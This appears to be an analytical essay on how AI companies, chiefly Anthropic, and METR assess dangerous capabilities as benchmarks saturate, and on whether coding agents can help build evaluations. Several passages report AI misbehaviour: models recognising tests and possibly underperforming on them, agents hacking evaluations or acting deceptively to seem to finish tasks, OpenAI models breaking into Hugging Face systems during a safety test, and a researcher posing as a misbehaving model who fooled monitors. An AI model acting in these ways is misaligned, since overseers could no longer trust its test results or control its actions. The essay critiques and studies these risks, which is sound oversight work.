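Opus 4.6 passed five of the seven tests. Anthropic judged that most of its automated tests could no longer rule anything out and said it would probably discontinue them. In theory, failing one test is enough to rule out that a model could replace entry-level researchers, if every one of them could pass it. But many of them probably couldn't write the compiler either, so a model could fail that test and still be able to replace them.

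The first row shows how much ruling out a dangerous capability depends on the scaffold. With its standard scaffold, Anthropic measured a speed-up of 190×, which it equates with just under 8 hours of expert work. An experimental scaffold gave 427×, well above the 300× that it equates with 40 hours. If Anthropic had tried only the standard scaffold, it would have credited the model with less than 8 hours of expert work instead of more than 40.

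Faulty tasks can also produce a false rule-out, because a low score that would make a model look weak on a leaderboard is taken here as evidence of safety. For a lower threshold, Anthropic used the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take a developer more than an hour. The model had to solve more than half, and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24, just short of 22.5. If three of the 45 were impossible to pass, it solved more than half (50.6%) of the rest. OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 16% of the whole benchmark, a rate that would mean about seven flawed tasks in the 45. The result had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already adopted the safeguards for that threshold.

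### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then followed up with these five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. It reports that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, which reduced the count from 5 of 16 to 0.

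The system card mentions no follow-up with the other eleven, who might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. Rechecking just the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. The sample is also so small that, even if the 16 had been chosen at random, a count of zero would be consistent with about a fifth of the staff believing the model could reach the threshold.

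Employees know the job better than outsiders, and they named specific weaknesses in the models, such as managing their own work over a week-long task. Anthropic also included people who weren't heavy users of its models. But employees have a stake in the company, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's judgement of the risk rested primarily on this survey. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

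Anthropic itself called its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It therefore prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed it. This was sensible because it didn't depend on the survey being right.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that the model sped up training code by about 52× on a recurring test, compared with roughly 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If this is the test with the 4× threshold in the table, Mythos Preview scored about 13 times the threshold. Scores can keep rising, but they no longer help decide whether a model can replace a researcher.

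By then Anthropic was using another threshold for automated research, a "dramatic acceleration" to twice the normal pace. In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than its most capable existing model. That comparison saves a lot of testing, but it is only as reliable as the assessment of the stronger model.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

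In seven months, Anthropic went from asking whether a model could do certain tasks to asking how fast its models were improving. It measures the rate of improvement with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result again depends on benchmarks.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Opus 4.6 also scored too high on many of the biology tests for them to rule out dangerous capability. It scored 48% on a set of virology questions on which experts average 22%, and it was Anthropic's first model to pass the lower threshold on all six short computational tasks. Anthropic then relied mainly on trials with people. In one, experts used the model to write a detailed laboratory plan, and reviewers counted critical errors out of a possible 18. The plans averaged 6.6 errors, far above the 1.8 at which Anthropic would no longer rule out the capability. That average was also above Anthropic's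 previous limit of 4.5.

The trial is less useful for comparing models. Participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 errors, but they had four days instead of three, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is less dangerous.

Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, given 30 attempts at each. On CyberGym, another security benchmark, it solved 66% of tasks on the first attempt. Anthropic considers all its cyber tests saturated and says it can no longer use them to track progress, although the CyberGym score seems to leave some headroom. It plans to invest in harder tests and in monitoring for misuse. Monitoring can reveal hacking ability fairly quickly because attackers and defenders already use the models. Waiting for evidence from real misuse would be far more dangerous in biology.

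### Will any benchmark from 2026 still work in 2027?

In April 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Existing tests had little room left to measure progress, since Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks. Timing people on enough longer tasks could cost over a million dollars, and models might solve most of those tasks before the test was ready.

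Progress has not slowed so far. METR's November measurements imply that time horizons double about every 110 days. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in April 2026 would double nearly four times by mid-2027, to about 175 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Cost is the weakest part of the argument, because a million dollars is little to a company that trains frontier models. Time is a stronger constraint. Several teams could build tests at the same time, but a person needs more than a month to complete a 175-hour task, and someone first has to design and check it.

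A test can rule out a dangerous capability only if it is too hard for the model but easier than the dangerous task. Some tests from 2026 could still be hard in mid-2027, but difficulty alone is not enough. On the Erdős benchmark, for example, the best model solved only 2 of 68 problems under the standard limits. Yet a model could fail all 68 and still be able to help an attacker or automate routine research. As models approach the dangerous capability, fewer tests meet both conditions. A model that has the capability should pass every valid test for it, so no test can honestly rule it out, however much money is spent.

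The prediction is therefore quite plausible for AI research, where models have already passed most of Anthropic's tests. It is less certain for dangers that depend on hands-on laboratory skill, though text benchmarks never measured that skill well. Old benchmarks can still rule out dangerous capabilities in much weaker models.

### Surveys, trials and forecasts

Surveys are cheap and quick, but METR (2026) warns that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. In February, the 16 employees estimated on average that Opus 4.6 made them about 2.5 times as productive. In April, staff put the figure for Mythos Preview at about 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this and guessed that AI had really sped up their work by about 1.55 times. By October, employees using the best internal model reported being about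 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat program, and METR considered it very weak evidence. It could still fit a much smaller effect on the company as a whole. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest no faster, all the work together would take half as long. Measures of output have a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

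Uplift studies measure people's work directly, but the people who benefit most from AI may not want to take part. METR (2026) found this in a study of software developers. As developers came to expect more from AI, the study probably lost its most active AI users, whose results would matter most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Its newer fixed-task pilot gives everyone an AI model, so nobody has to work without one. Biology trials have taken months, by which time the AI company may have released a stronger model.

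Forecasts take fewer resources than trials, but well-informed people have recently guessed too low. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR later estimated 1.9 times.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can avoid some of these problems if the company lets them see internal data. In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report that covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but criticised the methods behind that conclusion, as thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also notes. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards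 or training. Its agreement therefore depended on an upper limit to what the models could do, which saturated tests can no longer provide. METR wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

The second review was much larger. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and held about 15 interviews with key staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and training efficiency, and the company's own analyses.

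METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had probably crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The index alone can't show whether it had, because its range includes values below and above 2. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts all of the extra speed or only the part caused by AI. If AI caused 80% of it, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), with a range of 1.4 to 2.4.

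The index may also exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Using the internal data as well, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Readers can't check most of that internal evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only what kinds of data it had seen, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details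 were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

The second reason is serious, because if the danger is that AI research accelerates too quickly, publishing how to accelerate it would add to the danger. But the company that benefits from secrecy also decided what to remove. A second independent reviewer or a government body could check the removals against the full text without making it public. thezvi favours a subpoena from Congress.

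Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions except where METR notes it. That pilot covered the risk from AI agents inside the companies, and probably required fewer details about how to train better models.

Even the redacted November report gave the public information it could not have learned from Anthropic's own account. METR also compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

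### Models that recognise tests

A test can't rule out a dangerous capability if the model deliberately does badly on it. To do badly only on tests, a model must be able to tell them from real use. Opus 4.6 often can, even when it doesn't mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but its ability to recognise tests makes that finding harder to interpret, because a model might behave well either because it is safe or because it has noticed the test.

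Anthropic has tried suppressing a model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, then rerunning the test. If the model scores higher or behaves worse, its original result was misleading. If nothing changes, the model may be honest, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity.

Testing also depends on the models being tested. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. It considered the risk of doing this small for Opus 4.6, but warned that staff may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

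### Access for outside testers

METR had 11 weeks inside Anthropic because the company invited it. Axios reports that other testers often share a single connection to a new model and soon reach its usage limits, so they can't run large tests in the few days they have. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its research. An evaluator that depends on companies for access can still publish unwelcome findings, as METR did in November, but a company can refuse its next request for access.

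Testing just before release may also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests, so outside testing should start then. But tests of dangerous capabilities can also be risky. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, after its own incidents, temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

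### Laws and company policies that depend on tests

In its first RSP, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to withhold any model that tests showed to be too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. Other leading developers adopted similar policies. Anthropic also promised to define the next level of danger, including early-warning tests for it, before training models at the current level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that by May 2025, the policy had general thresholds for the next level but no longer included the detailed warning tests.

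Version 3 of the RSP, from 2026, relies less on fixed tests. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues that the risk is acceptable. It is also working towards regular outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy as a plan that the company can change at any time, with no real commitments.

A good reason for the change is that a strict rule tied to a saturated test would block a model for passing something easy. But outsiders can tell whether a company has broken a fixed rule much more easily than whether its argument is strong enough. Treating a threshold as crossed whenever the company can't rule it out, as Anthropic partly did with Opus 4.6, would keep the rule firm without requiring a new benchmark. The safeguards would then have to be good enough to make a capable model safe, and METR had little confidence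 in them in its October review.

The law also leaves much of this to developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe the tests. The EU's AI Act is vague about methods too. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. The acceleration that METR measured in November came largely from such models.

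## AI-written evaluations: what coding agents speed up

The coding agents that speed up research inside AI companies can also help people build tests. But programming is only part of that work, so agents probably won't end the shortage of good benchmarks soon. People still have to decide what to measure and check that the finished test measures it, and models have so far done poorly at designing evaluations.

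### From an idea to a working test

A team that builds a test for AI agents chooses an ability to measure and invents tasks that require it. The team programs the computer environment in which the agent works, and writes a reference solution and a grader for each task. If it wants a human baseline, it pays people to do the tasks. It also has to check the tasks for faults, run the models and read the transcripts, which record each agent's steps.

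Designers have to forecast what models will be able to do, because they usually aim for tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, models can do tasks 10 times as long after one year and 100 times as long after two, so it's easy to choose tasks that will be too easy. There is little sign that agents can do this planning for people. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents as significantly weaker on challenges that require strategic judgment.

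Agents are much better at programming the environment. METR found that when progress is easy to verify, as it is when reimplementing a program or making it faster, agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. Much of an environment is also easy to verify, because a team can test whether it starts and gives the agent its tools. But an environment can run perfectly and still contain the answer, as happened with the commit histories in SWE-Bench Pro. Shared software also reduces the amount of new code a team needs. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations in the cloud, and Hawk's outside users include at least one government unit.

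An agent can write a reference solution and tests that accept it, but those tests may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones. Agents can help find both faults. Several can attempt the task from the instructions alone, and if the tests reject an attempt that a reviewer considers correct, the tests are too strict. Another agent can try to pass the tests with deliberately wrong work, as a model did in Rajan's audit.

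Models can only estimate a human baseline. There was no money to pay people to do the machine learning tasks in WeirdML, so language models predicted how long a human researcher would need. Based on these predictions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 38 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 12, and horizons doubled every 4.8 months. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap doesn't prove the predictions wrong. Checking their accuracy would require timing people on at least some of the WeirdML tasks.

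The best evidence that agents help comes from quality checks. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an agent-led review found 200 broken tasks and engineers found 249. An AI-assisted review also found most of the known errors in FrontierMath. In both cases, people made the final decisions.

Running the models is partly routine. OpenAI's agents monitored training runs well but succeeded at only 35% of the tasks that involved launching them. Watching a large evaluation for crashes is similar to monitoring a training run, so agents can probably do much of it.

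Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a passing result isn't always a real success. METR found that in some apparently successful attempts at long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. AI can read far more transcripts than a small team, as it did in Cursor's study of SWE-Bench Pro, but people at METR still review the suspicious ones.

### METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations

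METR's November 2026 update included a test of whether models could design AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the designs, and none was good enough to use, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Yet the same update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, provided the answers can be checked.

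The designs had improved, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with Newsroom America's report that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A design can be useful without being ready to use, for example if it gives a researcher a good idea or saves a day of drafting. Opus 5.5's rating fits Faisal's wording better, since METR would be unlikely to rate designs that helped nobody even borderline above the bar. On either account, METR's researchers still had to design their own evaluations.

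Neither account compares the models' designs with designs by people under the same conditions, even though many human ideas for tests fail too. If METR's staff accepted only 10% of their colleagues' first drafts, equally good models would have all of their designs rejected 35% of the time if they submitted 10 (0.9^10), but only 4% of the time if they submitted 30. A blind comparison would also guard against bias, because the people scoring the designs were judging whether AI could do part of their own job.

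Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check success quickly, so it is hard to use for training models to design evaluations. A benchmark's quality may take months to become clear, as it did with SWE-Bench Pro. A developer could instead train a model to satisfy expert reviewers, but the model might learn to write proposals that only look convincing.

Models did worse than people on the task of scoring philosophical arguments. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR had also used in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Designing evaluations also involves judging arguments, because a designer has to decide what a high score would prove.

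Earlier in the year, METR had given agents eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Eight is still a small number of tasks that test judgment. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" within a year is encouraging, but we can't tell from those labels how long it will take models to produce designs that METR would use.

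### Bloom: generated tests of behaviour

Some systems already generate tests once a person has decided what to measure. Anthropic built two of them, Petri and Bloom, because evaluations take a long time to develop and can quickly become obsolete. Petri explores a model's behaviour through conversations with simulated users and tools, and can reveal problems that nobody had asked about. Bloom measures how often one behaviour occurs and how severe it is.

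A researcher might want to know how often a model hides its own mistakes. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* describes how Bloom tests for a behaviour like this in four automated stages. One agent interprets the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and a second agent invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Bloom then runs the scenarios on the model, and an LLM judge scores the transcripts. The researcher doesn't have to write each conversation by hand or build new software for each behaviour.

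To validate *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared its scores with their own hand-labelled judgments and found a strong correlation. They also tested it on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and it reliably distinguished these from ordinary models. They published the software along with results for four behaviours on 16 models.

As with the Remote Labor Index's automatic judge, a strong correlation is enough to rank models but not to measure how often they misbehave. If Bloom's judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, a model that misbehaved in 1% of scenarios would appear to misbehave in about 6%.

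Testing Bloom on deliberately misaligned models is a good check because the researchers know what it should find. The test shows that Bloom can detect faults that people thought of and planted, but it may not detect subtler ones that arise by accident in ordinary training.

Bloom's rates also don't show how often a model misbehaves in everyday use. Its scenarios try to provoke the behaviour, so a model that misbehaves in 10% of them may do so far less often with real users. It may also misbehave more often with real users if it recognises the scenarios as tests and behaves well in them. METR's first Frontier Risk Report put little weight on benchmarks of this kind and relied more on real incidents and on what it learned about the companies' training. Bloom is more useful for comparing versions of a model, provided they are equally likely to recognise the tests.

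### Turning code repositories into tasks

Public code projects already contain problems with known solutions, so software can turn them into tests. The SWE-bench pipeline confirmed that each task's tests could detect the original fix, but not that they would accept an equally good alternative.

Few pull requests became sound tasks. If OpenAI had excluded tasks from all of SWE-bench at the same rate as from its sample, about 730 would have remained, fewer than 1 in 100 of the original pull requests. OpenAI's rule was strict, so the true number of sound tasks was probably higher. A low yield matters little if software does the filtering and new pull requests keep coming, as they do for SWE-rebench.

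Coding agents could improve such pipelines by doing work that Scale AI paid people to do for SWE-Bench Pro, such as adding missing requirements to vague instructions. But an agent that writes instructions to match the tests will also copy the tests' mistakes. In the Flipt task, whose tests require a wrong answer, it would write clear instructions for building the bug. The task would then look consistent, and the error would be harder for a reviewer to spot.

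Generated tasks are also limited by their source. A pipeline that builds tasks from bug fixes produces more tests of bug fixing, no matter how many projects it covers. Someone still has to notice that another ability matters and find a way to test it.

### When coding is half the work

If coding takes up a share *c* of the work and becomes *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1/((1 − c) + c/k)

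If coding takes half the time needed to build a test and becomes five times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.7 times faster, or 1/(0.5 + 0.1). Even if coding took no time, the job would be only twice as fast.

The assumed fivefold speedup may be too high or too low, depending on the work. METR measured a speedup of 1.8 times between two Claude models. If the coding half of the job sped up by only that much, the whole job would be about 1.3 times as fast. The speedup over working without AI could be much larger.

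Once coding is fast, speeding up the rest of the work helps far more than speeding up coding further. Increasing the coding speed-up from 5 times to 50 times would raise the overall speed-up from 1.7 times to about 2.0. Keeping the coding speed-up at 5 times and doing everything else twice as fast would raise it to about 2.9. Progress on METR's design task could therefore matter a great deal, even if models never produce a finished evaluation by themselves.

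Faster drafting can also create more work for reviewers. Suppose a person needs 20 hours to write a task, a reviewer needs 4 hours to check it, and half of the tasks are good enough to keep. Each usable task then takes 48 hours of work. If an agent writes the drafts with one hour of supervision, each draft takes only 5 hours of human time, including review. But if just 10% of the drafts are good enough, each usable task takes 50 hours, slightly more than before. If a quarter are good enough, it takes 20 hours.

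This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every faulty draft. If they miss some, a benchmark drafted by agents can contain many faulty tasks. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of faulty tasks and never reject sound ones. Out of 1,000 drafts with a fault rate of 10%, they would accept 900 sound tasks and 20 faulty ones, so about 2% of the benchmark would be faulty. With a fault rate of 50%, they would accept 500 sound tasks and 100 faulty ones, so about 17% would be faulty.

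Selecting tasks that current models fail would raise the share of faulty tasks, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam. At the success rates in the earlier example for that exam, the share would rise from 17% to about half. A team that uses agents to write hard tasks should spend much of the time it saves on having people fully solve a random sample of them.

### Arguments for and against AI-built tests

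The strongest reason to want cheaper tests is that a team could replace them before they leak. A company could also have tests written for its own private code and documents, which public benchmarks don't cover. Evaluators could build larger benchmarks, too. When a model scores about 50% on two separate sets of 100 tasks, the scores can differ by about 14 points by chance. With 5,000 tasks in each set, that margin shrinks to about 2 points. But generated tasks often resemble one another, so 5,000 of them may provide much less information than 5,000 independent ones.

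A model that has to produce the reference solution itself has trouble writing tests it can't already pass. However, some tasks are much easier to create than to solve. For example, a program can instantly multiply two large prime numbers to create a test in which another model has to find them from the product. Tests can also reuse existing software, since people have already written the solution. MirrorCode does this, using the original program to show what the model's copy should do. These methods don't work for every ability. For example, nobody has an equally simple way to generate a new research question together with proof that it was worth asking.

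Blind spots that models share are harder to avoid. If the model that writes a test overlooks a certain failure, the test won't cover it, and a similar model that grades the results may miss it too. Using models from several developers would help, though they are trained on much of the same text. A team can also plant mistakes to see whether its automated checks find them, but it can plant only mistakes that people have thought of.

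Agents may also cut corners when they build tests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. An agent that can't build a valid grader might therefore produce one that only looks valid. Deliberate sabotage is a more serious possibility, but METR knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

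Monitoring offers some protection. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Monitoring should cover an agent's reasoning as well as its code, especially if the agent works on software that will test its successor or the agent itself. Opus 4.6, for example, debugged its own evaluation.

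Heavy use of agents is also expensive for outside evaluators. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. A team of ten evaluators who used them at the median rate for 250 working days would spend $6 million a year. OpenAI doesn't have to pay list prices for its own models. Coding agents could therefore widen developers' advantage over the independent groups that check their claims.

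The same agents also speed up the development of the models that the tests have to measure. Suppose a test takes six months to build and time horizons double every 3.6 months. By the time the test is ready, models can do tasks about 3.2 times as long as when the work began. If agents speed up the building by 1.7 times, it takes 3.6 months, and horizons only double. But if agents also make models improve twice as fast, horizons grow fourfold in those 3.6 months, more than they would have grown in six months without agents. Such a speed-up is plausible, since METR estimated in November that AI progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed.

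Developers can put more of their own staff on safety work. At OpenAI, documented time spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, as the company hired new people and researchers moved from other areas. No other major research area there had a larger absolute increase. The figure measures effort rather than results, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the time went into building tests.
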